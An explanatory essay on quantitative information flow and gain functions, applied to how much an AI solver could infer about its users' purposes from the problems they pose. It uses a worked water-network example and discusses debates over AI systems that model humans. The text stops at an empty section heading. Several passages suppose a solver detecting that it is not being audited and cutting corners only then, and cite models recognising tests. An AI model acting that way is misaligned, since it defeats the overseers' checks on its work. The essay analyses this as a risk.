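# Gain functions for measuring what an AI solver could do with knowledge of its users' goals

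## What can a solver learn about its users from the problems they pose?

Quantitative information flow is a branch of computer security that measures how much an observer can learn about a secret from a system's output. Researchers usually apply it to systems such as password checkers, voting protocols and releases of personal data. Within this theory, gain functions measure the value of a leak by what the observer could do with it. The observer can also be an AI system that receives technical problems from people and returns solutions (a *solver*). In that case, the secret is the user's *purpose*, meaning their reason for posing the problem, and the solver observes the problem itself.

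AI safety researchers have argued for years over whether to build AI that is strong in a technical domain but knows little about people. The idea is that such a system would have a hard time deceiving or manipulating them. But every problem it receives comes from somebody who wants it solved for some reason, and the data, the constraints and the level of detail can all depend on that reason.

### The case for a solver that knows little about people

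In one version of the proposal, called STEM AI, developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internals to make sure that its reasoning stayed within those subjects. Narrow systems of roughly this kind exist. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a survey of research directions, describes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as highly intelligent in one domain but without autonomy or generality, and so easy to control. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues for deliberately narrow models in work such as structural analysis, on the grounds that a model that cannot handle unfamiliar questions is much less likely to answer them confidently and wrongly. Neither argument depends on the model being ignorant of people, though, and a model could be narrow in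 both senses and still know a good deal about its users.

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the argument for keeping a solver ignorant of people in particular. By a human model they mean, roughly, any model of what people value or approve of, or of how they think and behave. Their main worry is about audits. In their example, a city wants an advanced AI to design its mass transit system, but nobody is quite sure the AI is safe. The engineers run it in isolation on data from a made-up city, then on data from stranger made-up cities, and the designs look sensible each time. They must then decide whether to run it on the real city's data.

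The engineers can only check whether a design looks good to them. For Kumar and Garrabrant, how well its looks indicate its quality depends on what the system knows. If the system knows about transit and nothing about engineers, a design that looks good probably is good, because the system had no way to aim for the engineers' approval. If it also has a model of what engineers approve of, it may have fitted its design to their approval at the expense of how well the trains run. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the material. The higher the student's score, the less reliably it measures knowledge of the subject. Leaving out human models does not entirely remove the problem, because engineers who reject odd-looking designs and then debug the system are still, over many rounds, selecting for designs that get past them. But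 this pressure is weaker, because it acts only between versions of the system and not within each run.

Bugs are the other main concern. If a mistake leaves a system pursuing the wrong objective without limit, it seems better for that objective to be something abstract, like solving puzzles, than something close to human preferences with the sign reversed. OpenAI once had a small accident of this sort while fine-tuning a language model, when a code change flipped the sign of the reward. Because human raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, the model learned to write fluent text of that kind. The team was asleep and noticed only when training had finished. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a good psychological model makes it easier to find the mistakes people will make and the loopholes they will overlook, so only a small design change separates a system that models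 people accurately from one that manipulates them. If a system encodes human values, outsiders can also threaten the things it values. And a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

Rohin Shah, then also at DeepMind, replied that the proposal gives up too much. People can make AI systems safer by overseeing how they reason, but a system that has to satisfy human overseers is likely to learn about them, so keeping it ignorant of people means giving up that oversight. When Shah and Garrabrant debated the matter in 2021, they spent much of the debate on what exactly the overseers grade. Grading results can give a system very little information about people, since a predicted protein shape either matches the measured one or doesn't, whereas grading the reasoning also gives it information about what the grader considers good reasoning. Shah guessed, with an admittedly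 made-up number, that grading a physics system's reasoning would multiply the information about humans in it by ten. For a sales or marketing system, he guessed that it would add perhaps 1%, because the task already involves so much information about people.

Shah also doubted that a system ignorant of people would be much use. Each bit of information about what people want halves the range of behaviours a system might adopt, so the most useful systems will be those that take in the most bits and read them correctly, and they will understand people well. An ignorant system might also not stay ignorant. Shah was fairly comfortable with a technical system somewhat smarter than people, but thought a vastly smarter one with goals of its own might seek resources, start learning about the outside world and find out about people very quickly.

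By then Garrabrant's reasons had changed. The strongest was now that overseers might, with enough work, learn to tell a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people, whereas Garrabrant saw no hope of telling a system that models people honestly from one that models them to manipulate them. Both researchers' positions therefore depend on oversight. Both thought the approach without human models was unlikely to work. Shah preferred an approach that seemed more likely to succeed. Garrabrant was pessimistic about that one too, and wanted somebody to look into the approach without human models because it was neglected.

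Developers have mostly not tried to keep AI systems from modeling humans. Kumar and Garrabrant thought an AI trained on text and video made by people was much more likely to develop models of humans than one trained in a computer-generated world. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that developers now often train on web-scale text. What a solver already knows from its training is a separate difficulty, but even a solver trained in a sealed simulator would have to receive its problems from somebody.

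### How a problem carries its purpose

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant discuss implicit human models and concede that even tasks that seem independent of people reveal a little about the motives behind them. A transit system is an easy case, because people will ride it and the specification has to reflect that. Less obviously, an abstract puzzle also contains information about its designer, especially if the designer built it to encode a practical problem.

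Anyone who poses a technical problem has to decide which quantities to fix, how precise to be, what to minimise, and how much of the working to ask for. These choices depend on what the person wants the answer for. Someone who wants to repair a pump needs to know which valves to close, while someone who wants to put a price on the whole system needs the replacement cost of every pipe and will supply the data for it. Neither mentions a purpose, but a solver that has seen enough requests can infer the purpose from the request.

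Information about users is hard to filter out of the problems they pose. An intermediary could delete names and pleasantries, but the revealing part is often a constraint that the answer has to respect, and a solver that never sees the constraint will return a plan the user can't use. Standardising requests with one form for everybody would help, but the form would collect data that some users don't need and leave out data that others do. More generally, a safety measure that relies on keeping a fixed set of facts from a system gets weaker as the system gets better at inference.

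### Secret, prior, channel and posterior

A leak can reveal only part of a secret. In *Experiments in Information Flow Analysis*, McIver (2019) gives the example of a mother's maiden name. Someone who learns only the mother's nationality can rule out some names and finds others more likely. Quantitative information flow makes this idea precise, and Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025) give the standard definitions in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*.

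The *secret*, X, is what the observer does not know, which here is the user's purpose. The *prior* assigns a probability p(x) to each possible purpose x before the solver reads the query. It might be based on the solver's previous users, or on information about the organisation that pays for the solver.

The *channel* is a table with a row for each purpose and a column for each query the solver might see. The entry C(x, y) is the probability that a user with purpose x sends query y, so each row adds up to 1. Real channels fall somewhere between one whose rows are all identical, where the query leaks nothing about the purpose, and one in which no two purposes ever produce the same query, where a single query reveals the purpose.

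The *posterior* is the list of probabilities after the solver has read the query, and Bayes' rule produces it. For each purpose, multiply the prior probability by the channel's entry for the query that arrived. The result is the probability that a user has this purpose *and* sends this query. Add these products up over all the purposes to get p(y), the overall probability of seeing the query. Then divide each product by the total:

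p(x | y) = p(x) × C(x, y) / p(y)

The left-hand side is the probability of purpose x given query y. The solver learns about the user through the multiplication, which gives more weight to purposes that tend to produce the query it received. The division only rescales the products so that they add up to 1 again.

A solver can be right about a user without having learned anything from the query, which is one reason to keep prior and posterior apart. Leakage covers only what the query adds. *Self-Defense* (2024), which applies the theory to attacks that work out which websites people visit, gives the example of an attacker who guesses a password, either because the system leaks or because the user picked a weak one. Similarly, a solver whose users nearly all want maintenance plans can guess "maintenance" without using the query and be right most of the time.

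The analysis also favours the observer by assuming that it knows the channel as well as the prior. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) notes that this assumption is typical. For a solver, knowing the channel means knowing how often each kind of user writes each kind of query, which a real system would have to estimate.

Authors in this field call the observer the *adversary*. The word names a role in the model and implies no hostility. El Emam and Malin (2015) explain this to medical researchers in *Concepts and Methods for De-identifying Clinical Trial Data*. A sponsor who shares patient data should treat each recipient as a potential adversary when estimating the risk that somebody identifies a patient, but this casts no doubt on the recipient's intentions. Some flows of information are also welcome. Soares and colleagues mention census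 statistics, which exist to reveal trends in the population. A user may likewise be glad if the solver works out what the plan is for, since the solver can then return a better plan.

### The water network

A small example shows all of these parts at work. A solver plans a city's water network. Users send it a description of the pipes and ask for a plan. Each request has one of four purposes, with these prior probabilities: routine maintenance (A, 1/2), expansion of the network (B, 1/4), sale of the network (C, 1/8), and an audit of the solver's own answers (D, 1/8).

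The query comes in a short form or a long form. The short form might give the layout and the demand for water, and the long form might also include the age and cost of each pipe and a request to show the working. How often each group of users chooses each form defines the channel. Maintenance crews use each form half the time, planners of an expansion always use the short form, and auditors and people preparing a sale always use the long form.

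Suppose the solver receives the short form. The product of prior and channel is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for purpose A, 1/4 × 1 = 1/4 for B, and 0 for C and D, because those users never send a short query. These products sum to 1/2, which is the probability of the short form, and dividing by that sum gives a posterior of 1/2 each for A and B. If the solver receives the long form instead, the products are 1/4 for A, 0 for B, and 1/8 each for C and D. They also sum to 1/2, so the posterior is 1/2 for A, 0 for B, and 1/4 each for C and D.

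| Purpose | Prior | Chance of short form | Chance of long form | Posterior after short form | Posterior after long form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: routine maintenance | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B: expansion | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| C: sale | 1/8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| D: audit | 1/8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

The posteriors, weighted by how often each query occurs, must average to the prior, so we can use this to check the arithmetic. For B, the average is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4, which equals the prior.

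Kumar and Garrabrant's worry also applies to the audit row, though here it has nothing to do with training data. The chance of an audit doubles to 1/4 after a long query and falls to zero after a short one, so a solver that receives a short query can be certain that nobody is checking its answer. Evaluators already face a similar problem with real systems. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, models can now often detect when they are being tested, which makes the test results less trustworthy.

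The probability of routine maintenance is 1/2 both before and after the query, whichever form arrives, even though the probabilities of the other three purposes each either double or drop to zero. The query therefore gives the solver no information about whether the job is maintenance.

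## Why is it not enough to count the bits that leak?

Whether the water-network query leaked anything depends on the measure of leakage. Researchers in quantitative information flow have mostly used two, both in bits. For this query, one gives half a bit and the other gives zero.

### Shannon leakage

The older measure starts from Shannon entropy, which expresses how uncertain someone is about a secret. The formula is

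H(X) = − Σ p(x) × log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all the purposes. Halving a purpose's probability adds one bit to its logarithm, so the prior gives 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits. The same sum over the posterior gives 1 bit after a short query and 1.5 bits after a long one. The two forms are equally common, so the average uncertainty that remains, written H(X | Y) with Y for the query, is 1.25 bits. *Shannon leakage*, also called mutual information, is the average fall:

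H(X) − H(X | Y) = 1.75 − 1.25 = 0.5 bit

A game of yes-or-no questions gives this number a meaning. Entropy is the smallest average number of such questions that it takes to find out the secret, as lecture notes from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, explain. Before the query arrives, the best plan is to ask "Is it maintenance?", then "Is it expansion?", then "Is it a sale?", stopping at the first yes. That takes 1.75 questions on average. After the query it takes 1.25, so reading the query saves half a question. (The match is exact here because every probability is a power of one half. In general the average only approaches the entropy, when the questions cover many secrets at once.)

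Measuring a threat by Shannon leakage therefore assumes an adversary who can ask questions like these and get true answers. A solver that may ask its user clarifying questions comes fairly close to this. But Claude Shannon designed the measure for engineers, whose basic problem he described in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) as reproducing at one point a message selected at another. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, object that mutual information still gets its practical meaning from transmission and compression, while an adversary usually wants to guess something.

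### Min-entropy leakage

The second measure starts from the guess. The *vulnerability* of the secret, V(X), is the probability of its likeliest value, which is also the chance that an adversary who has seen nothing guesses it in one try. After the query the adversary can pick the likeliest purpose in whichever posterior results, and succeeds on average with probability

V(X | Y) = Σ p(y) × max p(x | y)

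where the sum runs over the queries and the maximum over the purposes. *Min-entropy leakage* is the logarithm of the factor by which the query raises this chance:

log₂ ( V(X | Y) / V(X) )

Min-entropy leakage gets its name because it equals the fall in min-entropy, log₂(1 / V(X)). One bit of leakage means that the query doubles the chance of a correct guess.

In the water network, V(X) is 1/2. Maintenance also has probability 1/2 after either form, and no other purpose has more, so V(X | Y) is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2. The ratio is 1 and the leakage is 0 bits. The two measures disagree because entropy depends on every probability, while vulnerability depends only on the largest. The query considerably changes the probabilities of expansion, sale and audit, but none of them becomes more likely than maintenance.

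Issa and colleagues point out that if one value keeps a probability of at least 1/2 after every possible observation, the observation doesn't help anybody guess the secret or any fixed property of it. For example, suppose the solver is guessing whether the request is an audit. Before the query, "no" is right 7/8 of the time. After a short query it is certainly right, after a long one it is right 3/4 of the time, and the average of the two is again 7/8. The solver learns something about audits in either case, but on average it is no better at guessing whether it faces one.

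### Smith's two programs

Min-entropy leakage owes much of its standing to Geoffrey Smith, a computer scientist at Florida International University. Most of the field used Shannon leakage when he published *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* in 2009. The paper's central pages, reproduced in Aarhus University's lecture slides *Quantitative security* (2025), rely on two small programs. Each takes a secret 8k-bit whole number, with every value equally likely, and prints something that an adversary can read.

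The first program prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last k + 1 bits of the secret. Because each program's output depends only on the secret, its Shannon leakage is the entropy of its output. The first program prints 1 for 7/8 of all secrets, which contributes 7/8 × log₂(8/7), or about 0.169 bits. Its other outputs have a total probability of 1/8, and log₂(1/p) is 8k for each, so together they contribute k bits. The first program therefore leaks about k + 0.169 bits and the second leaks k + 1. The figures below are for a 64-bit secret, where k is 8.

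| Output of the program | Shannon leakage | Chance of guessing the secret in one try | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole secret if divisible by 8, otherwise 1 | 8.169 bits | about 1/8 | about 61 bits |
| The last 9 bits of the secret | 9 bits | 1 in 2⁵⁵ | 9 bits |

The second program is slightly worse by Shannon leakage, but an adversary who reads its output has only about one chance in 36 quadrillion of guessing the secret, compared with one in eight for the first program. Shannon leakage is misleading here because it averages over all the secrets. The first program completely exposes one secret in eight and reveals almost nothing about the rest, so the average uncertainty it leaves, nearly 56 bits, looks very safe.

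Fano's inequality does connect entropy to guessing. The chance that a single guess fails is at least (H(X | Y) − 1) / log₂(n − 1), where n is the number of possible secrets. Smith found this bound too weak to be useful. If a program prints 5 bits of a 32-bit secret, the inequality guarantees that a guess fails at least 81% of the time, but the guess actually succeeds only about once in 134 million attempts. For the water network, it guarantees a failure rate of at least 16%, and the true rate is 50%.

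Smith addressed this by defining the measure according to the guarantee one wants, which introduced vulnerability into the theory. Vulnerability ranks the two programs in the order most people would expect.

### The case for Shannon leakage

Not everybody was persuaded. *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes the dispute as long-standing, although the Aarhus slides now call min-entropy the consensus.

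One defence is that entropy limits how quickly an adversary can find a secret by trying values in turn. Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, considered a codebreaker who tries keys from the likeliest to the least likely and learns after each attempt whether it was right. If the entropy is at least 2 bits, the average number of guesses is at least

1/4 × 2^H(X) + 1

so each further bit of entropy roughly doubles the minimum. The bound can be quite accurate. With 27 bits of a secret still unknown and all values equally likely, it comes to about half the true average.

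It doesn't apply to the water network, whose entropy is only 1.75 bits, but the guesses are easy to count there. Going through the purposes in order takes 1.875 guesses on average before the query and 1.625 after it. By this measure the query does leak, saving the solver a quarter of a guess on average.

Massey's bound does not guarantee that a secret with low entropy takes few guesses to find. Suppose that a secret has a million possible values, one with probability 0.9998 and the others sharing the rest equally. Its entropy is below 0.01 bits, yet finding it takes 101 guesses on average, because the search takes so many guesses in the rare cases when the first one is wrong. Massey showed that the average can be arbitrarily large even when the entropy is arbitrarily small. A secret with a high average may still be unsafe. An adversary facing Smith's first program needs about seven billion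 billion guesses on average for a 64-bit secret, but gets it on the first try one time in eight. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024) still builds measures on the number of guesses, including some for an adversary who cannot keep track of earlier guesses.

Malacaria (2011) made a different defence in *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow*. Smith's comparison uses a prior in which all secrets are equally likely, and Malacaria doubted that an analysis of a program should depend on something outside the program. If one program leaks at least as much as another by Shannon's measure under *every* prior, then under every prior it also makes the secret at least as easy to guess, in any number of tries. The converse is also true. So entropy and guessing put programs in the same order when the comparison must hold under every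 prior.

The theorem is sound, but it doesn't rank Smith's two programs, because neither is worse under every prior. If the secret is always odd, for example, the first program always prints 1 and leaks nothing, while the second still reveals the last nine bits. The result also covers only systems in which the same secret always produces the same output, but maintenance crews use both forms of the query. A solver that already knows roughly who its users are will use only the prior based on that knowledge.

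The water network already illustrates what seems to me the better argument for Shannon leakage. Issa and colleagues require any leakage measure to be zero only when the observation is independent of the secret. Shannon leakage meets this requirement, but min-entropy leakage does not, since it is zero for a query that rules out an audit half the time.

### What a single guess leaves out

Smith answered the objection that real adversaries get more than one try by noting that m tries succeed with probability at most m × V(X). If a practical number of tries gives an adversary a serious chance, one try must therefore give a noticeable one. This argument works well for passwords, which have a vast number of possible values. It doesn't help with four purposes and a vulnerability of 1/2, because the bound for two tries is then 1, which rules nothing out. The solver's actual chance of naming the purpose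 within two tries is 3/4 before the query. Afterward it is 1 if the query is short and still 3/4 if it is long, for an average of 7/8. The query therefore helps a solver that can prepare two plans, even though its min-entropy leakage is zero.

The number of guesses the adversary gets and the consequences of a wrong one also matter. Smith compared the first program with a third, which prints all but the last three bits of the secret. Both have a min-entropy leakage of about 61 bits out of 64, and both give the adversary about one chance in eight of guessing the secret in one try. With eight tries, the third program is far worse, because the adversary can try all eight remaining values. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the first is worse, because the adversary can tell whether the output reveals the whole secret and guess only when it does. Smith conceded that a single number could hardly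 capture such a range of threats, but thought one-guess vulnerability basic enough to build on.

A solver could be in the same position as the adversary with the alarm if it would cut corners only when certain that nobody was checking. It is never certain before it sees the query, but it becomes certain whenever the query is short, which is half the time. Its guesses about audits are no more accurate on average, but it now knows when they can't be wrong.

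An adversary sometimes needs only part of a secret. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that holds 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and reveals the password of one user, chosen at random. The adversary's chance of guessing the whole list rises from 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in 2⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible, but the adversary can now log in as that user.

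Min-entropy leakage also doesn't measure how close a wrong guess is. A lecture at École Polytechnique uses the map coordinates of a laboratory as the secret. A guess that is off by one street is almost as good as the right answer for finding the building, but it counts the same as a guess on the wrong continent. Similarly, a solver that mistakes a sale for an audit may do little harm if users with either goal want the same figures.

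In each of these cases, the number of bits has a clear meaning only once the adversary's aim is specified. Gain functions put that aim into the formula, and Alvim and colleagues show that Shannon leakage and min-entropy leakage are both special cases. In *The lattice theory of information* (1953), Shannon observed that writers had given the word "information" many different meanings, and he expected several of them to prove useful enough to last. He wrote that it was "hardly to be expected that a single concept of information" would serve every application.

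## What is a gain function, and how does it measure leakage?

Smith conceded in 2009 that one number could hardly cover every threat. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012), which Smith co-wrote, presents a measure that takes the threat as an input. The paper describes an adversary by a set W of actions it could take and a *gain function* g(w, x), which gives the worth of taking action w when the secret is x. In the simplest cases an action is a guess at the secret, but it can be anything whose worth depends on the secret, and there can be more or fewer actions than secrets. In the original version, gains range from 0 for a worthless action to 1 for an ideal one.

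The analyst has to choose the gain function, because the mathematics doesn't determine which one to use. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2020) note in the textbook chapter *Posterior vulnerability and leakage* that the choice reflects the circumstances and how important it is to keep the secret, and that it can vary with the adversary and the analyst. Two analysts can therefore correctly report different amounts of leakage for the same solver, users and queries.

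*A Generalized Leakage Interpretation of Alpha-Mutual Information* (2026) still builds on this definition, in which an adversary sees some data and picks an action to suit a gain function, but it replaces the ordinary average of the gains with a broader family of averages.

### From gains to vulnerability

Suppose the solver planning the water network can attach one appendix to each plan. The appendix can be a list of valves to close during repairs, a forecast of future demand, or a table of what each pipe would cost to replace. The gain is how useful the user finds the appendix, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures in this example are made up.

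| Appendix | A: maintenance | B: expansion | C: sale | D: audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve list | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Demand forecast | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost table | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Before the query arrives, the solver has only the prior to go on. To find the expected gain of an appendix, multiply its gain for each purpose by the probability of that purpose, and add up the results:

- Valve list: 1/2 × 1 = 1/2
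- Demand forecast: 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 1 = 3/8
- Cost table: 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 1 = 3/8

The valve list does best. Its expected gain, 1/2, is the *prior g-vulnerability*:

V_g(X) = max Σ p(x) × g(w, x)

where the sum runs over the purposes and the maximum over the actions.

Once the query has arrived, the solver does the same sums with the posterior. A short query leaves maintenance and expansion at 1/2 each, so the valve list is still worth 1/2, but the forecast is now worth 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/8 and wins. A long query leaves maintenance at 1/2 and puts sale and audit at 1/4 each. The cost table then wins, also with 5/8. The *posterior g-vulnerability* is the average of these best results, weighted by how often each query occurs:

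V_g(X | Y) = Σ p(y) × max Σ p(x | y) × g(w, x)

Both forms are equally common, so the average is 5/8. The maximum is inside the sum over queries because the solver chooses its appendix after reading the query.

The calculation has a shortcut. Bayes' rule makes p(y) × p(x | y) equal to p(x) × C(x, y), the product of the prior and the channel's entry, so nobody needs to work out the posteriors at all. Romanelli and Palamidessi (2020), in *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning*, use this form:

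V_g(X | Y) = Σ max Σ p(x) × C(x, y) × g(w, x)

For the short query, the best appendix contributes 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 1 × 1 = 5/16. The long query contributes another 5/16, so the total is again 5/8.

*g-leakage* compares the two vulnerabilities, either as a ratio, (5/8)/(1/2) = 1.25, or as a difference, 5/8 − 1/2 = 1/8. The 2012 paper takes the logarithm of the ratio, which gives 0.32 bits. Romanelli and Palamidessi remark that recent work no longer uses the logarithm, but it makes comparison with the older measures easier.

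Like "adversary", the word "vulnerability" implies no harm to the user: here it measures how useful an appendix is.

### How the identity gain function gives back min-entropy leakage

*Connections between g-leakage and the Dalenius desideratum* (Smith, 2014) explains ordinary vulnerability as the chance of winning a guessing game. A gain function gives each guess a score instead of a win or a loss.

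The original game is the special case in which the actions are the four purposes and the score is 1 for naming the right purpose and 0 for naming a wrong one. This scoring rule is the *identity gain function*. The expected gain of a guess w is p(w), the probability of that purpose, because every other term is multiplied by 0. The best guess is therefore the most likely purpose, and V_g(X) is its probability, which is Smith's V(X). The same holds within each posterior, so V_g(X | Y) is V(X | Y), and the logarithm of V_g(X | Y) / V_g(X) is min-entropy leakage.

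That leakage was zero for the water network, but the same query from the same users leaks 0.32 bits to a solver that is choosing an appendix. The solver has the same knowledge in both cases. The query never makes expansion more likely than maintenance, but it makes expansion likely enough that the forecast is a better choice than the valve list, because maintenance crews can also make some use of the forecast.

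### Why the average query cannot hurt the solver

A solver that reads the query before acting needs a rule that assigns an action to each form of query. With three appendices and two forms of query, it has nine possible rules, such as "forecast after a short query, cost table after a long one". Romanelli and Palamidessi define the posterior g-vulnerability as the expected gain of the best such rule. This definition implies that leakage is never negative.

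Three of the nine rules ignore the query and always attach the same appendix. Each has the same expected gain as its appendix had before the query, because the posteriors, weighted by the probability of each query, average to the prior. The prior g-vulnerability is the highest expected gain among these three rules, and the posterior g-vulnerability is the highest among all nine, so the posterior g-vulnerability cannot be lower. The same argument works for any gains and any number of actions and queries.

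**The leakage is zero exactly when one action stays best after every query.** If there is such an action, no rule does better than always taking it, so reading the query adds nothing. If there isn't, any rule that ignores the query takes an inferior action after at least one query, and a rule that switches to a better action there gains more. An action that ties for best counts as best, as guessing "maintenance" does after a short query.

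Min-entropy leakage can be zero even when the adversary's beliefs change a lot. Alvim and colleagues (2014) give the example of an imperfect cancer test in a population where one person in 125 has the disease. The test comes back positive for 90% of those who have cancer and for 7% of those who don't. A positive result raises the probability of cancer from 0.8% to about 9.4%, which any patient would want to know. But "no cancer" is still the best single guess after either result, so the test's min-entropy leakage is zero.

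A different gain function changes the measured leakage. Suppose a correct "cancer" earns 1 and a correct "no cancer" earns 1/124, so that finding the rare case counts for much more than clearing a healthy person. Before the test, both answers have an expected gain of 1/125. After it, the best answer is whatever the test indicates, and the g-vulnerability rises by a factor of 1.83.

All of this concerns the average over queries, and a particular query can leave the solver worse off than before. When the solver guesses whether a request is an audit, "no" has a 7/8 chance of being right before the query and only a 3/4 chance after a long one, so the long query has leaked 3/4 − 7/8 = −1/8. Soares and colleagues discuss a starker case, in which a program's output reveals the first bit of a two-bit secret. The output rules out a value that had probability 7/8 and leaves two others equally likely,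 which raises the adversary's entropy from about 0.67 bits to 1 bit. By the traditional calculation, the program has leaked −0.33 bits, even though the adversary knows more than before.

Soares and colleagues trace the problem to using the prior both to choose the adversary's action and to judge how well that action will do. Once an output has arrived, the prior still records what the adversary used to believe, but it is a poor standard for judging that particular run. They instead judge the old choice and the new one by the same updated probabilities. For the long query, both choices are "no audit", which is right 3/4 of the time, so the leakage is zero instead of negative. The distinction matters to anyone monitoring a solver one conversation at a time, but someone deciding beforehand whether to deploy it can use the average.

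### The password database

The database of 1,000 passwords is a problem for min-entropy leakage because that measure counts only a guess at the whole list. It is also a problem for g-leakage.

Every possible list of passwords is equally likely, and printing one random user's password reveals 10 of the list's 10,000 bits. The chance of guessing the whole list therefore rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, a factor of 2¹⁰, so the leakage under the identity gain function is 10 bits.

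A thief can get into the system with any one user's password. For this goal, each action is a pair consisting of a user and a password. There are 1,000 × 1,024 such pairs, far fewer than the number of possible lists. The gain is 1 if the named user has that password and 0 otherwise. Before the program runs, each pair has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, so the prior g-vulnerability is 2⁻¹⁰. Afterward, the thief names the pair that the program printed, which is certain to be right, so the posterior g-vulnerability is 1. The ratio of posterior to prior is again 1,024.

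| Adversary's aim | Vulnerability before | Vulnerability after | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the whole list | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰ | 1,024 (10 bits) | less than 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰ |
| Guess any one user's password | 2⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 1,024 (10 bits) | about 0.999 |

The second gain function was meant to express a threat that the first one missed, and it does, since the vulnerability under it goes from about one in a thousand to certainty. But the leakage is 10 bits under both gain functions, so anyone who read only the number of bits would conclude that changing the gain function had made no difference.

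### Ratio and difference

The 2014 paper by Alvim and colleagues gives the database as a reason to also measure leakage by subtraction. *Additive g-leakage* is V_g(X | Y) − V_g(X), and the ratio version is called *multiplicative*. The thief's additive leakage is about 0.999, while that of the adversary who wants the whole list is less than 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, a decimal with about 3,000 zeros after the point.

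A ratio shows how many times better off the adversary is but not the level it started from, so a harmless leak can look enormous when the probabilities are very small. The paper gives the example of a vulnerability that rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁷⁰⁰. This is a leak of 300 bits, thirty times what the password program leaks, but the adversary still has almost no chance of success.

Subtraction has the opposite weakness. Rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and from 0.000001 to 0.300001 are both differences of 0.3, but in the second case an attack that was practically impossible now works almost one time in three. Alvim and colleagues consider the second rise far more significant, and suggest, "roughly speaking", that a leak is significant only if it is large by both measures. This rule of thumb works well for their examples, since the password thief has a large ratio and a large difference, whereas the adversary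 who wants the whole list has only a large ratio. The paper doesn't set thresholds for what counts as large.

Smith points out that the ratio, its logarithm and the difference always rank two channels in the same order if the prior and the gain function are fixed. The vulnerability before the query is then the same for both channels, so the channel with the higher posterior g-vulnerability leaks more by all three measures. If the water company wants to know whether a redesigned query form would reveal less to the solver, it can use any of the three measures for any one aim of the solver.

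The password puzzle, by contrast, compares different gain functions on a single channel, so the starting vulnerability changes too and Smith's result doesn't apply. Asking which of a solver's possible aims a query would serve best is also a comparison between gain functions, and the ratio alone can mislead. The difference can mislead too, unless the gains for the various aims are in the same units.

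### What happens when the gains change scale

The 2014 paper derives how changing the gains affects leakage. The appendix example illustrates this with gains in money. If an appendix with a gain of 1 brings in $80, one with a gain of 1/4 brings in $20, and one with a gain of 0 brings in nothing, the solver's operator expects $40 per request from the best fixed appendix and $50 if the solver reads the query first.

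Multiplying every gain by the same positive number multiplies both vulnerabilities by that number, so their ratio doesn't change. It was 1.25 before the gains were in dollars, and it is 1.25 in dollars or cents. The difference does change, from 1/8 to $10, or 1,000 cents, so it can only be interpreted if its unit is stated.

Adding the same amount to every gain, by contrast, changes the ratio but not the difference. If each user also pays a flat fee of $40, the operator expects $80 without the query and $90 with it. The difference is still $10, because the operator collects the fee whichever appendix the solver picks, but the ratio drops to 1.125. A large enough fee would bring the ratio arbitrarily close to 1, and the leakage in bits arbitrarily close to zero, without changing what the solver learns or does. So a ratio needs a meaningful zero point, as in the password database example, where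 a gain of zero means the thief doesn't get in.

The difference also stays the same when the added amount depends on the user's purpose. Suppose people preparing a sale pay $16 extra whichever appendix they get. They make up 1/8 of users, so this adds an average of $2 per request to both figures. The figures become $42 and $52, and the gap is still $10. The extra payment doesn't change the value of a better choice because it doesn't depend on what the solver chooses.

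| Change to the gains | Effect on the ratio | Effect on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all by the same positive number k | none | multiplied by k |
| Add the same amount to all | changes | none |
| Add an amount for one purpose, whatever the action | changes | none |

The $10 is what reading the query is worth per request. Alvim and colleagues make the same point about attacks. If the gains are the adversary's earnings, additive leakage is the money the adversary can expect from carrying out the attack, and an adversary who can predict the costs will compare the two. If working out the likely purpose of each request takes $12 of computing time, the operator loses $2 per request by doing it. If the appendices bring in ten times as much, the same analysis is worth $100, well above its $12 cost. The ratio is 1.25 in both situations, so the operator cannot use it to tell which one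 applies.

### Penalties and the limits of the ratio

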